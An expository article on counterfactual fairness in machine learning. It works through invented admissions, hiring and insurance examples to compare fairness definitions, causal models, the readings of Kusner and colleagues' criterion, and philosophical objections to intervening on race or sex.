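# Counterfactual fairness: judging a decision about one person, and moving from individuals to populations

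## Group fairness, individual fairness and the causal models behind counterfactuals

Counterfactual fairness is a criterion for judging decisions about people, such as whom a university admits or a bank lends to. A decision about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had that person's sensitive attribute been different. The sensitive attribute is the characteristic, such as race or sex, whose influence on the decision is in question. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed the criterion in *Counterfactual Fairness* for predictions made by machine-learning systems, though it applies equally to a rule that a clerk follows by hand.

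The criterion formalises something a rejected applicant might ask: "would I have been admitted if I had belonged to the other group?" The obvious evidence to reach for is the admission rate of each group. It doesn't answer her, and an invented university shows why. Its applicants belong to one of two groups, A = 0 and A = 1, and each applicant's score is

X = 70 − 10A + U

Here U stands for all other differences between applicants, such as preparation or luck on the day. It follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 in both groups. Belonging to group 1 therefore lowers an applicant's score by ten points. The university admits everyone who scores at least 70 (the single-cutoff rule), which is 50% of group 0 and about 16% of group 1.

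Suppose two rejected applicants from group 1 scored 66 and 55. The equation gives U = 6 for the first, so in group 0 she would have scored 76 and been accepted. It gives U = −5 for the second, so she would have scored 65 and still been rejected. The gap between the groups' acceptance rates, 50% and 16%, therefore doesn't determine whether a particular rejected applicant would have been accepted in group 0.

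Rates can mislead about whole groups too. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied and 34% of the women (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020, *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*). Within departments the rates were about the same, but women had applied more often to the departments that rejected most applicants. The admission rates can't show whether the university was fair, because that depends on how applicants came to choose their departments and on how one judges that choice.

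### Four definitions that need no causal model

The simplest way to pursue fairness is to leave the sensitive attribute out. Fairness through unawareness requires only that the decision, written Ŷ, be a function of the other observed features:

Ŷ = f(X)

The single-cutoff rule satisfies unawareness because the university looks only at the score, but A has already lowered the score. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) argue in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that unawareness is ineffective because of "redundant encodings", which are ways of predicting the sensitive attribute from other features.

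Leaving out the protected attribute A can even introduce unfairness. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer in a world where aggressive drivers like red cars, and drivers of one race also like red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that prices on colour alone overcharges drivers of that race. An insurer that also knows each driver's race can subtract the part of the colour preference that is due to race and price on the rest, which is aggression.

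Demographic parity looks at results instead of inputs. It requires the same distribution of decisions in every group, which for a yes-or-no decision means

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The single-cutoff rule fails badly, selecting 50% of one group and 16% of the other. It also fails the looser "80% rule", which requires the lower selection rate to be at least 0.8 times the higher. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) describes that rule as a guideline from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission for spotting possible discrimination, not a legal test.

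Parity constrains only percentages, so a decision-maker can satisfy it in bad faith. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) describe one who matches the required rates but deliberately selects unqualified members of a group in order to build a case against the group later. Hardt and colleagues also object that if the outcome being predicted is correlated with A, parity rules out even a perfect prediction of it.

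Their own proposal, equality of opportunity, compares only the people who would turn out well. Let Y be the outcome the decision-maker cares about, with Y = 1 for someone who repays the loan or finishes the degree. The requirement is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Under equal opportunity, people who will repay have the same chance of getting the loan whichever group they belong to. A stricter version, equalized odds, also requires equal rates among those with Y = 0. A perfect predictor always satisfies both criteria, which is a virtue only if Y is trustworthy. In a policing example from Kusner and colleagues, Y records whether a resident has been arrested, and police patrol some neighbourhoods far more than others. Y = 0 then means only that the police haven't caught someone, and equalising rates based on that record does not correct the unequal policing.

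Dwork and colleagues took a different route and compared pairs of people. Their rule is that similar people should get similar treatment, or for any two people i and j,

D(M(i), M(j)) ≤ d(i, j)

M(i) is the set of probabilities with which person i receives each possible decision. D measures how far apart two such sets are, and d measures how far apart two people are for the task. If d(i, j) = 0.1, then under the most common choice of D, the chances of admission for i and j may differ by at most ten percentage points. A hard cutoff at 70 rejects an applicant who scores 69 and admits one who scores 70. The rule forbids this unless d puts the two applicants at the maximum distance from each other. Dwork and colleagues therefore allow decisions that are partly random.

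Nearly all the difficulty is in choosing d. The group-1 applicant with a score of 66 is similar to a group-0 applicant with 66 if d measures distance by score, but to one with 76 if it measures distance by U. Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying the metric is "one of the most challenging aspects" of their framework. They also allow for adjusting it, and give the example of admissions offices that add points to the test scores of students from disadvantaged groups.

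*What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) sorts fairness definitions by whether they concern groups or individuals, and by whether they rest on associations in the data or on causes. Demographic parity and equality of opportunity are associative and concern groups. The similarity rule and counterfactual fairness both concern individuals, but the similarity rule is associative and counterfactual fairness is causal.

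Hardt and colleagues gave the best argument that the causal model matters, although it counts against their own kind of definition. They constructed two scenarios, which can be illustrated with lending. In the first, repayment is correlated with group membership, and the lender's most accurate score combines the applicant's financial record with a stand-in for the group, such as the language spoken at home. In the second, wealth differs between the groups, wealth alone drives repayment, and the most accurate score is wealth. Only the first score looks like profiling, yet they chose the numbers so that group membership (A), repayment (Y) and the score have exactly the same joint distribution in both scenarios. Any test computed from those three quantities must therefore give the same result in both.

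Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*. Even when the features through which A may legitimately influence the decision are already specified, no criterion computed from the joint distribution can in general determine whether A also influences the most accurate predictor by some other route. The construction needs finely balanced numbers, and Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that the data can sometimes be enough under a standard assumption that rules out such balance. They argue, however, that people who design predictors naturally produce it.

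### Graphs, equations and interventions

The two lending worlds differ in how their data came about. A causal graph is the usual way to write this down. It has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. The invented university's graph is A → X → Ŷ, plus an arrow U → X. The score X is a mediator because A affects it and it affects the decision Ŷ. The missing arrows are assumptions too. Having no connection between A and U assumes that the groups do not differ in preparation or luck.

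In a causal model of the Berkeley admissions dispute, gender affects the decision through the applicant's choice of department, and may also affect it directly. Someone who regards the choice of department as the applicant's own affair will look for bias only in the direct effect.

A graph shows what affects what, but not by how much. A structural causal model adds that. Kusner and colleagues take their definition from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has three parts: the background variables U, which no observed variable causes; the observed variables; and a function for each observed variable that computes it from its direct causes and from U. With a probability distribution over U, the model generates a whole population. For the university it reads:

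- A = 0 or 1, as birth settled it
- X = 70 − 10A + U
- Ŷ = 1 if X ≥ 70, and 0 otherwise

Each of these equations runs only from cause to effect, so its terms can't be rearranged as they can in ordinary algebra. Changing A changes the score, but adding ten points to somebody's score doesn't move them into another group.

An intervention replaces one of these equations and leaves the rest alone. To find out what would happen if everyone belonged to group 1, we replace the first equation with A = 1 and run the model again. This is written do(A = 1), and on the graph it erases any arrows that point into A. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses the pressure gauge on an espresso machine to illustrate the difference between observing a value and setting it. A reading of zero is good evidence that the boiler has no pressure, but breaking the gauge and forcing the needle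 to zero doesn't change the pressure in the boiler.

At the invented university, seeing and doing give the same admission rate for group 1. The rate is 16% among people who belong to group 1, and it would be 16% if everyone belonged to group 1, because nothing influences both A and the score. When something does influence both (a confounder), the two rates can differ greatly.

Nabi and Shpitser give an example in which the sensitive attribute is a past conviction, which employers in some US states may not hold against an applicant. Half the applicants are men. In the invented data, 99% of the men and 1% of the women have a conviction. The employer hires 6% of men with a conviction and 20% of men without, and 1% of women with a conviction and 5% of women without. The overall hiring rates hide this discrimination, at 5.95% for people with convictions and 5.15% for those without, because nearly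 everyone with a conviction is a man and the employer prefers men. If convictions were instead assigned by intervention, both groups would be half men and half women, and the employer would hire 3.5% of people with convictions and 12.5% of those without.

A counterfactual uses the same replaced equation but keeps U at its value for the person in question. For the applicant with 66, solving 66 = 70 − 10 + U gives U = 6. Replacing A's equation with A = 0 and keeping U = 6 gives X = 76 and Ŷ = 1. This altered decision is written Ŷ<sub>A←0</sub>(U). The score determines U exactly in this invented case, but observed features usually only make some values of U more likely than others, so the answer is a probability.

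### Three levels of causal question

Pearl arranged causal questions on three levels, which Kaddour and colleagues summarise as seeing, doing and imagining. Information from one level is generally not enough to answer questions on a higher one.

| Level | Question about the invented university | Answer under the single-cutoff rule |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | What share of group 1 does it admit? | About 16% |
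| Intervention (doing) | What share would it admit if everyone had A = 0? | 50% |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | Would the group-1 applicant who scored 66 have got in with A = 0? | Yes, with a score of 76 |

The second and third rows both set A to 0, but they treat U differently. The intervention leaves U as varied as it was in the population, so the 50% is an average over all its values. An applicant asking about her own case needs the counterfactual instead, because it uses what her score reveals about her U.

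An average can hide unfairness to an individual, as a small table invented by Makhlouf and colleagues shows. It lists 12 women and 12 men who applied for jobs and includes the decision each would have received as the other gender, which no real dataset could record. The employer hires 5 of the 12 women and 5 of the 12 men, so demographic parity holds. If all 24 applicants had been women, the employer would have hired 12, and if all had been men, 9, so being a woman helps on average. But the third woman on the list did not get a job and would have got one as a man. Five of the 24 decisions depend on gender, and hers is the only one of the five that goes against women. She has a valid complaint, which neither the equal hiring rates nor the favourable average reveals.

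Kusner and colleagues point out that a rule equalising only the average effect could still discriminate strongly against half the population and strongly in favour of the other half. They describe the reply that this does not happen in practice as "just a counterfactual claim in disguise".

Matching people on their features doesn't reach the third level either. If a group-1 applicant and a group-0 applicant both score 66, her U is 6 and his is −4, so they differ in preparation or luck despite having the same score. The single-cutoff rule rejects both, so the comparison shows no effect of group, even though she would have been admitted had she belonged to group 0. If the university switches to a corrected rule that admits anyone for whom X + 10A is at least 70, she gets in and he doesn't, so group appears to affect the decision. But the corrected rule is equivalent to admitting everyone whose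 U is at least 0, so no applicant's decision would change with their group.

### Where the criterion came from

In 2017, Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus, Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva turned the third-level question into a requirement on predictors. They described their approach to fairness as the first explicitly causal one, which slightly overstates its novelty. *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2016) had already used a causal network to separate direct from indirect discrimination, treating each as an effect that travels along its own set of paths.

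Two more causal proposals appeared in 2017. In one, Kilbertus and colleagues, working independently, called modelling counterfactuals for each individual "a delicate task". They preferred to ask what happens when one intervenes on a proxy for the protected attribute, such as a name, which an experimenter can change.

Nabi and Shpitser defined discrimination as an effect of the sensitive attribute along paths that someone has judged impermissible. In support, they cited a US appeals court, which said in 1996 that the central question in an employment case was whether the employer would have acted the same had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". They take the quoted condition literally, changing the attribute only as far as the decision is concerned and leaving the person's job-related characteristics as they were.

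On that reading, if the applicant's score of 66 counts as a job-related characteristic, it stays the same when her group changes. She misses the cutoff in either group, so she has no grounds to object to the single-cutoff rule. Under Kusner and colleagues' basic definition, the score changes with the group. It rises to 76, and she passes. The two readings give different results because they differ on whether the ten lost points belong to "everything else".

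## Stating what counterfactual fairness requires

Kusner and colleagues state the criterion as a single equation, which they call Definition 5. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for anyone with features x and attribute value a,

P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible decision y and every other value a′ that A can take.

Everything after the vertical bar is evidence about a real person, and it is the same on both sides. For a group-1 applicant who scored 65, the evidence is X = 65 and A = 1, and it is used only to narrow down her background variables U. The term before the bar is the decision, with her attribute set differently on each side. On the left, A←a sets A to the value it already has, so the left side is the ordinary probability of decision y for someone with her features, as Kaddour and colleagues note. On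 the right, A←a′ sets A to a different value and recomputes whatever depends on it, including her score. The decision on the right side then uses the recomputed score, not 65.

When Ŷ is a number, such as a predicted grade, "for every possible decision y" means that the whole distribution of predictions has to match, not just the average. The true outcome Y doesn't appear in the equation, so a fair predictor needn't be accurate. For example, a university that rejects every applicant satisfies Definition 5.

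### One applicant, step by step

Kusner and colleagues evaluate the right side using three steps from Pearl. These are the steps for the applicant with A = 1 and X = 65.

1. Abduction: infer U from the evidence. Since 65 = 70 − 10 + U, her U is 5.
2. Action: replace A's equation with A = 0.
3. Prediction: run the remaining equations with U = 5. Her score becomes 70 + 5 = 75.

| | As she is (A = 1) | Had she been in group 0 |
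|---|---|---|
| Score X | 65 | 75 |
| Single-cutoff rule (X at least 70) | Reject | Admit |
| Corrected score X + 10A | 75 | 75 |
| Corrected rule (X + 10A at least 70) | Admit | Admit |

Under the single-cutoff rule, her probability of admission is 0 on the left side of Definition 5 and 1 on the right. The definition must hold for every combination of features and group, so this one applicant is enough to show the rule is not counterfactually fair.

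One applicant's result can't show that the corrected rule is fair, because even the single-cutoff rule gives some people, such as anyone with a U of −5, the same decision whichever group they are in. Showing that the corrected rule is fair takes an argument that covers everyone, namely that its decisions depend only on U.

The single-cutoff rule fails for everyone whose U is at least 0 and less than 10. In group 1, these are the applicants who score from 60 up to 70, whom the university rejects but would have admitted had they been in group 0. In group 0, they are the applicants who score from 70 up to 80, whom it admits but would have rejected had they been in group 1. Both cases violate Definition 5, even though the applicants in group 0 benefit from their group membership.

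### Why the evidence includes the person's actual A and X

Some restatements of the criterion leave the evidence out. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, write it as

P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub> = 1) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub> = 1)

though they also mention a version for individuals. This equation compares the share of people who would get a positive decision if everyone had A = a with the share if everyone had A = a′. *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (2019) calls this kind of condition "population fairness" and treats it as a weaker requirement. It coincides with demographic parity when nothing in the causal graph affects A.

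A perverse admissions rule shows how much weaker the equation without evidence is than Definition 5. Suppose the university admits group-0 applicants who score at least 70 and group-1 applicants who score below 60. It would admit half the applicants if everyone were in group 0 and half if everyone were in group 1, so the equation without evidence holds. But the first half are the people with U of at least 0 and the second half are the people with U below 0, so changing any applicant's group would reverse the decision about her. The rule violates Definition 5 because an applicant's score and group together reveal her U.

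Holding the score fixed in both worlds causes the opposite trouble, since it condemns fair rules. Kusner and colleagues examine the contrast

E[Ŷ | do(A = a), X = x] − E[Ŷ | do(A = a′), X = x]

where E stands for an average. If Ŷ is the corrected score and x is 65, the two terms are 75 for group 1 and 65 for group 0. That ten-point gap is no sign of unfairness, because people with equal scores in different groups have different values of U.

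Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, calls such a contrast "non-sensical" as a causal effect, because the same person would not in general have the same X under both values of A. Silva, who helped propose the criterion, also explains why he and his co-authors made A and X prominent in the definition. They wanted to make clear that a predictor should take account of A, contrary to the idea of fairness through unawareness, and to allow mediators such as the score to be used as evidence about U.

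One could go further and add the decision itself to the evidence. Pearl and his co-authors had proposed a measure of this kind, the probability that a person who received decision y would not have received it under the other value of A:

P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(U) ≠ y | X = x, A = a, Ŷ = y)

Kusner and colleagues think this suits assessing an existing decision process. They rejected it for their own purpose, designing a new predictor, because a designer can't use the predictor's output as evidence about people's background variables before the predictor exists.

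### Every person, or equal chances among similar people

Does Definition 5 require that no individual's decision change, or only that the chances stay equal among people with the same A and X? Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, find the original paper ambiguous on this and separate three readings of it. In the notation used here they are:

- **No change for any U:** Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(u) = Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(u) for every value u.
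- **Mixed notation:** P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(u) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(u) = y | X = x, A = a).
- **Equal chances:** P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub> = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub> = y | X = x, A = a).

They take the mixed notation to be what Kusner and colleagues wrote, and prove that it is equivalent to requiring that the decision not change for any value of U. Once U is set to a particular value u, the model's equations determine the decision, so each probability is either 0 or 1. The evidence after the conditioning bar then adds no information, and equal probabilities mean equal decisions.

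The equal-chances reading is weaker. For a yes-or-no decision, Plečko and Bareinboim show that the difference between its two sides is

Σ<sub>u</sub> [Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(u) − Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(u)] P(u | x, a)

The bracketed term is an individual-level effect, the difference that A makes to one person's decision with U held fixed. The sum averages these effects over everyone who shares the same A and X, so it is a subgroup effect. Plečko and Bareinboim call this reading "population-level", although it averages only over people with the same features. The average can be zero because every individual effect is zero or because positive and negative effects cancel.

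To see them cancel, suppose the university drops its cutoff and assigns each applicant at random to one interviewer, who decides. Half the interviewers admit only members of group 0, and the other half admit only members of group 1. Two applicants from group 1 both score 65. An interviewer who favours group 1 admits the first, but would have rejected her had she been in group 0. An interviewer who favours group 0 rejects the second, but would have admitted him had he been in group 0.

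Half of the group-1 applicants who score 65 get in, and half would have got in as members of group 0. This satisfies the equal-chances reading, even though every one of these applicants would have received the opposite decision as a member of group 0.

Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, use the same construction, with a coin toss in place of the interviewer, to prove more generally that equal chances don't guarantee equal decisions unless the evidence one conditions on includes the decision itself. Pearl's measure does include it, and would show that the applicants whom the interviewers admitted had a probability of 1 of getting a different decision had they belonged to the other group.

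Fawkes and Evans also show when the gap closes. If Ŷ is a fixed function of the A and X in the evidence, everyone who shares that A and X gets the same actual decision, so the left side of Definition 5 is 1 for that decision and 0 for any other. The right side has to match, so all these people would have received the same decision under the other value of A too, except perhaps for a set of people with probability zero. Changes from "no" to "yes" can't cancel changes from "yes" to "no", because everyone starts from the same decision.

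Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, reach a similar conclusion for models in which A and X determine U exactly, and present it as a way to resolve the ambiguity that Plečko and Bareinboim raised. Fawkes and Evans's result covers more cases because it applies even when no one can work out U. It covers most machine-learning predictors, which compute their output only from recorded features, so the choice between the readings makes no practical difference for them.

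### The letter U

Silva replied that the ambiguity comes from two uses of the letter U, not from the definition. In a notation that the statistician Paul Holland popularized, Y<sub>a</sub>(u) is the outcome for unit u under A = a, and u is only a label, like a row number in a table. In a structural causal model, U stands for background variables that have a probability distribution. Pearl used the letter in both ways. Silva says the capital U in Definition 5 makes Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(U) a random quantity, so the definition means equal chances. Before the first draft of the 2017 paper, he had considered leaving U out of the equation, but he kept it because it shows more directly how an algorithm would infer U and then use it.

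Silva is right about the wording. The supplement to the 2017 paper gives a stronger condition, that the two decisions must actually be equal, and presents it as a change to Definition 5. That would make little sense if Definition 5 already required no change for any U. The confusion is understandable, though, because Kusner and colleagues also wrote that "A should not be a cause of Ŷ in any individual instance". The interviewers satisfy the equal-chances equation but violate that sentence for every applicant.

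Silva concedes that a person's decision can change while the equation holds, but only "in essentially useless scenarios". His example is a predictor that adds one irrelevant random number when A = 0 and a different one when A = 1. The interviewers formally fit that description, but their case matters in practice, because officials from each group favouring their own is a familiar form of discrimination. Silva's answer works for someone building a predictor from recorded features, which he stresses was the purpose of the definition. It works less well for an auditor whose data omit something that influenced the decisions, and who should therefore ask for more than equal chances.

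### The stricter version

The stronger condition in the supplement is

P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(U) = Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(U) | X = x, A = a) = 1

Among people with the same observed A and X, the decision must, with probability one, stay the same when A is switched to its other value. This is equivalent to requiring that the decision not change for any U, except that it allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. The interviewers' decisions do not meet this requirement.

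A lottery in which the university tosses a fair coin for each applicant also satisfies Definition 5 but may fail the stricter version. Definition 5 holds because every applicant has a 50% chance in either group. Whether the stricter version holds depends on how we model the coin. It holds if a single toss decides the outcome in both worlds, but if each world has its own independent toss, the two decisions differ half the time. If a predictor adds independent continuous noise in each world, the two predictions will almost never be exactly equal, even though their distributions are identical. No experiment could establish which model of the coin is correct, since nobody can toss it again in a world where the applicant belongs to the other group.

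Kusner and colleagues preferred Definition 5 partly because they thought it unclear whether independent randomness of this sort would be unfair at all. The answer seems to depend on where the variation comes from. It seems reasonable to agree with them about lotteries, since no one has a grievance over a draw that doesn't depend on group, but to disagree about interviewers who respond to a person's group.

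Later papers word the requirement differently. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) conditions on A = a and U = u but not on X. When A and U determine the features, this amounts to requiring no change for any U. *FairPFN* (2025), which presents a prediction model for tabular data, uses the mixed notation and gives the population-level version separately.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) defines the counterfactual differently. It infers a variable V from the person's features and attribute, then draws new features for someone with the same V and the other attribute value. The redrawn part represents outside disturbances, such as a distracting neighbour who affects whether a pupil finishes her homework. A pupil's prediction may then change just because her luck changed, so the criterion can sensibly require only equal chances. The paper proves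 that, under its causal assumptions, counterfactual fairness becomes demographic parity among people with the same V. "Counterfactually fair" can thus mean different things, and a reader has to check what each paper holds fixed and what it allows to vary.

### A sufficient condition that needs only the graph

Checking Definition 5 directly requires a complete causal model. Kusner and colleagues give a shortcut in Lemma 1, which states that Ŷ is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of variables that A does not affect, directly or indirectly. These variables are the non-descendants of A in the causal graph.

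The proof follows the three steps of the applicant's calculation. Let W be a variable that A does not affect. Then A does not appear in the equation for W or in the equations for anything W depends on. Setting A to a or to a′ does not change those equations, so for any given U they produce the same W. Both sides of Definition 5 use the same evidence about the person, so the distribution of U inferred from it is also the same. W therefore has the same distribution on both sides, and so does any function of variables that A does not affect.

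The lemma allows background variables as inputs, because no observed variable causes them. The corrected rule passes because, although it appears to use A and X, which the lemma does not allow, it combines them into 70 + U, and A drops out. Someone who rejected every rule with an input that depends on A would wrongly reject this one. The lemma also allows causes of A, so it would permit a predictor based on the race of an applicant's mother when A is the applicant's own race. Kusner and colleagues respond that the mother's race should normally count as a sensitive attribute too.

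The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the university admitted anyone whose score had a units digit of 5 or more. The rule's only input is X, which A affects. But changing someone's group moves their score by exactly ten points, so 65 becomes 75, 62 becomes 72, and the units digit stays the same. Nobody's decision depends on group, so this absurd rule is counterfactually fair. Fawkes and Evans have a similar example in which the sensitive variable adds 2 to a whole number and the outcome depends only on whether the number is odd or even.

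A small change to the model can break such exceptions. If group membership lowered a score by nine points instead of ten, 65 would become 74 and the digit rule would fail. Fawkes and Evans prove that when all the variables are discrete, in almost every causal model no function that takes a descendant of A as an input is fair. "Almost every" means that the models with exceptions have measure zero, as the points on a line do within a square. If A affects every recorded variable, then in nearly all discrete models the only fair functions of those variables are constants, such as admitting everyone. This result does not apply to the corrected rule, because the invented university has a continuous score from which one can recover U exactly. A real university would have to assume that its data allow such exact recovery.

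Zhou and colleagues use the same assumption more systematically. They take an ordinary, possibly unfair predictor and average its outputs for the person's actual and counterfactual features, weighted by the size of each group. Suppose the groups are equally large, and an applicant in group 1 scored 65 but would have scored 75 in group 0. If the predictor gives the applicant a 40% chance of finishing the degree in group 1 and a 70% chance in group 0, the averaged prediction is 55% in both cases. Its inputs all depend on A, but it is counterfactually fair if the counterfactual score of 75 is right.

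In one sense, the corrected rule, the digit rule and the averaged prediction are consistent with the lemma. Although this isn't obvious from their formulas, their decisions never change with A for any value of U, so they must be functions of U, which the lemma allows. The interviewers are a real exception, because their decisions satisfy Definition 5 on the equal-chances reading, yet any formula for them must include A.

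### How leaving out race can make a premium unfair

The red-car insurer shows why a fair predictor may need A in its formula. Kusner and colleagues prove the point for a linear version of the story, as their Lemma 3:

X = αA + βU

Y = γU

X measures the preference for red, U is aggressiveness and Y is the cost of accidents. The Greek letters are non-zero constants, and A and U are independent, with variances v<sub>A</sub> and v<sub>U</sub>. The insurer fits its prices by least squares, which chooses the coefficients that minimize the average squared error.

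If the insurer uses colour alone, the coefficient on X is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X:

λ = βγv<sub>U</sub> / (α²v<sub>A</sub> + β²v<sub>U</sub>)

This is not zero, so changing a driver's race from a to a′ changes her predicted cost by λα(a′ − a), even though her aggressiveness stays the same. The predictor satisfies fairness through unawareness but violates counterfactual fairness.

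Now let the insurer use both colour and race. Rearranging the equation for X gives U = (X − αA)/β, and therefore

Y = (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A

The right side predicts Y exactly, so least squares will find these coefficients. Kusner and colleagues get the same coefficients by inverting a covariance matrix. Substituting αA + βU for X turns the prediction back into γU, which doesn't change with race.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the two racial groups are equally large, so that v<sub>A</sub> = 0.25, and let v<sub>U</sub> = 1, α = 2, β = 1 and γ = 100 dollars. Then λ is 50. Two drivers of average aggressiveness, one from each group, have the same expected accident costs, but pricing on colour alone charges the group-1 driver 50 dollars more than the average premium and the group-0 driver 50 dollars less. It is also inaccurate for a group-0 driver with U = 1, who costs 100 dollars more than average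 but pays only the average premium. When the insurer adds race to the regression, all three drivers pay their expected costs.

Including A works here because race has no effect on accidents, but it isn't safe in general. Kusner and colleagues contrast this case with a university that predicts success after graduation, where discrimination by gender affects both students' grades and their later success. The second equation then becomes Y = γU + ηA. Least squares on X and A reproduces it exactly, so the prediction changes by η(a′ − a) when gender changes. A counterfactually fair predictor must keep γU and drop ηA, which the university can do only if it can estimate U.

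## Choosing the attribute, the imagined change and the permitted causal paths

The calculations so far took the causal model as given, including what it means to set A to 0. Anyone who applies the criterion has to settle that first, and they can't settle it from data. They must decide exactly what changes and when, and whether to protect the causes of A too. They may also think it is acceptable for A to influence the decision in some ways but not in others.

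### What changes, and when

In the admissions example, moving an applicant from group 1 to group 0 gives her ten more points. That assumes she belonged to group 0 from birth, so her group membership never lowered her score.

The imagined change can be much smaller. Nabi and Shpitser mention experiments in which researchers send employers résumés that are identical except for the names, some of which sound white and others African-American. The researchers change only the race that the employer perceives, leaving the applicant's schooling and experience the same.

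The imagined change can also happen at times in between. Suppose that six of the ten points group-1 applicants lose are due to worse primary schools and four to the subjects they take after the age of twelve. The table shows what happens to the group-1 applicant who scored 65 if she joins group 0 at different times. The corrected rule adds ten points only for applicants the university has recorded as group 1.

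| When she joins group 0 | Score | Single-cutoff rule | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 65 | Reject | Admit |
| At birth | 75 | Admit | Admit |
| At age twelve | 69 | Reject | Reject |
| When the university reads her application | 65 | Reject | Reject |

Fewer variables change with the attribute when the imagined change happens later. The single-cutoff rule passes a name-swap test for every applicant because the university looks only at the score, but it violates counterfactual fairness when the change happens at birth. The corrected rule is counterfactually fair when the change happens at birth but fails the name-swap test, because changing the applicant's recorded group removes the ten points that made up for her schooling.

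Both results are correct, because they measure different effects. A name swap tests whether the university responds to the group it sees on the form. Changing the applicant's group from birth also includes the effects of how schools treated her before she applied. An auditor who finds that changing the name makes no difference has therefore learned nothing about the ten points.

The imagined change can start even before birth. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) describes a simplified world in which a complex historical process produces both a person's race and their socioeconomic status at birth. If only the child's race changes, the family's wealth stays the same, because the child's race didn't cause it. If we imagine a different history for the whole family, its wealth may change too.

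### Can someone change race or sex and remain the same person?

It is easy to imagine a different name on an applicant's form but harder to imagine that the applicant had been of another race since birth, and several critics doubt that the second idea makes sense. The legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann has argued that the counterfactual causal model is the wrong way to detect discrimination in law and social science, as Kasirzadeh and Smart report in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021).

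Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the argument to causal graphs. Drawing an arrow from sex to choice of department means assuming that the two are separate, and that one could change how people choose departments without changing anything else about sex. This is an assumption of modularity, which means that intervening on one causal mechanism leaves the others unchanged. They think modularity fails for sex because many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status.

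They compare this with being Catholic. Suppose a graph has arrows from "Catholic" to Sunday Mass and to belief in the Pope's infallibility. If the graph is modular, every Catholic could start going to a Jewish service on Saturdays instead, and "Catholic" would still mean what it means now and have all its other effects. That seems absurd. Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, not a consequence of it in the way that a broken window is a consequence of a thrown rock.

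Their argument about sex relies on another comparison. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes, perhaps because a childhood bully had them, is irrational and unkind. But this is a different kind of wrong from sex discrimination, because attached earlobes have no social meaning. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, the trait would gain a social meaning, and rejecting those people would be much more like sex discrimination. Yet a causal graph would show this steering as a separate effect of having attached earlobes, and one could remove that effect without changing what it means to have them.

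Kasirzadeh and Smart reach a similar conclusion about race by elimination. If races don't exist, as racial sceptics believe, there is nothing to change. Social constructivists think that history and power created racial categories, and that the concept is worth keeping to fight injustice. Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that race in this sense can vary independently of that purpose. A modeller could switch race if it were a set of biological traits, but Kasirzadeh and Smart reject that view as scientifically outdated.

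Kusner and colleagues had already answered some of this. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many narrower interventions, each of which may be possible alone even if nobody could carry them all out together. Race is then something like a bundle of components, and randomising names changes one of them, "race perception". Nabi and Shpitser split causes in a similar way. For example, smoking exposes people to both smoke and nicotine, while a nicotine patch delivers only the nicotine.

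Silva dismisses the objection that race can't be a cause as "an old favorite zombie". Race has many aspects, and it isn't obvious that a single intervention could control them all, but some of them could still be causes.

Silva is right about that inference, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't make it. They object that the components change their meaning when separated, and they say explicitly that practical difficulty isn't the problem. Calling race a bundle doesn't answer their objection.

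The complaint is strongest against interventions on a whole society. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask what we would learn from the effect of sex on admissions in a world where men and women applied to mathematics at the same rate. In that world, mathematics might no longer be a "male" subject, and admissions officers might think differently about women who apply. An equation fitted to today's decisions might therefore not hold.

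A counterfactual about one applicant is much less disruptive. If she alone had grown up as a man, mathematics would still be a male subject and admissions officers would think about it as they do now. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one can tell a decision-maker that a candidate is a Catholic who doesn't go to Mass, and observe the result. They deny only that this separates the effect of Catholicism from the effect of its practices. Someone investigating an employer may not need that separation. An employer who turns people down because of African-American-sounding names is reacting to whatever those names mean to him, and the applicants object to that reaction.

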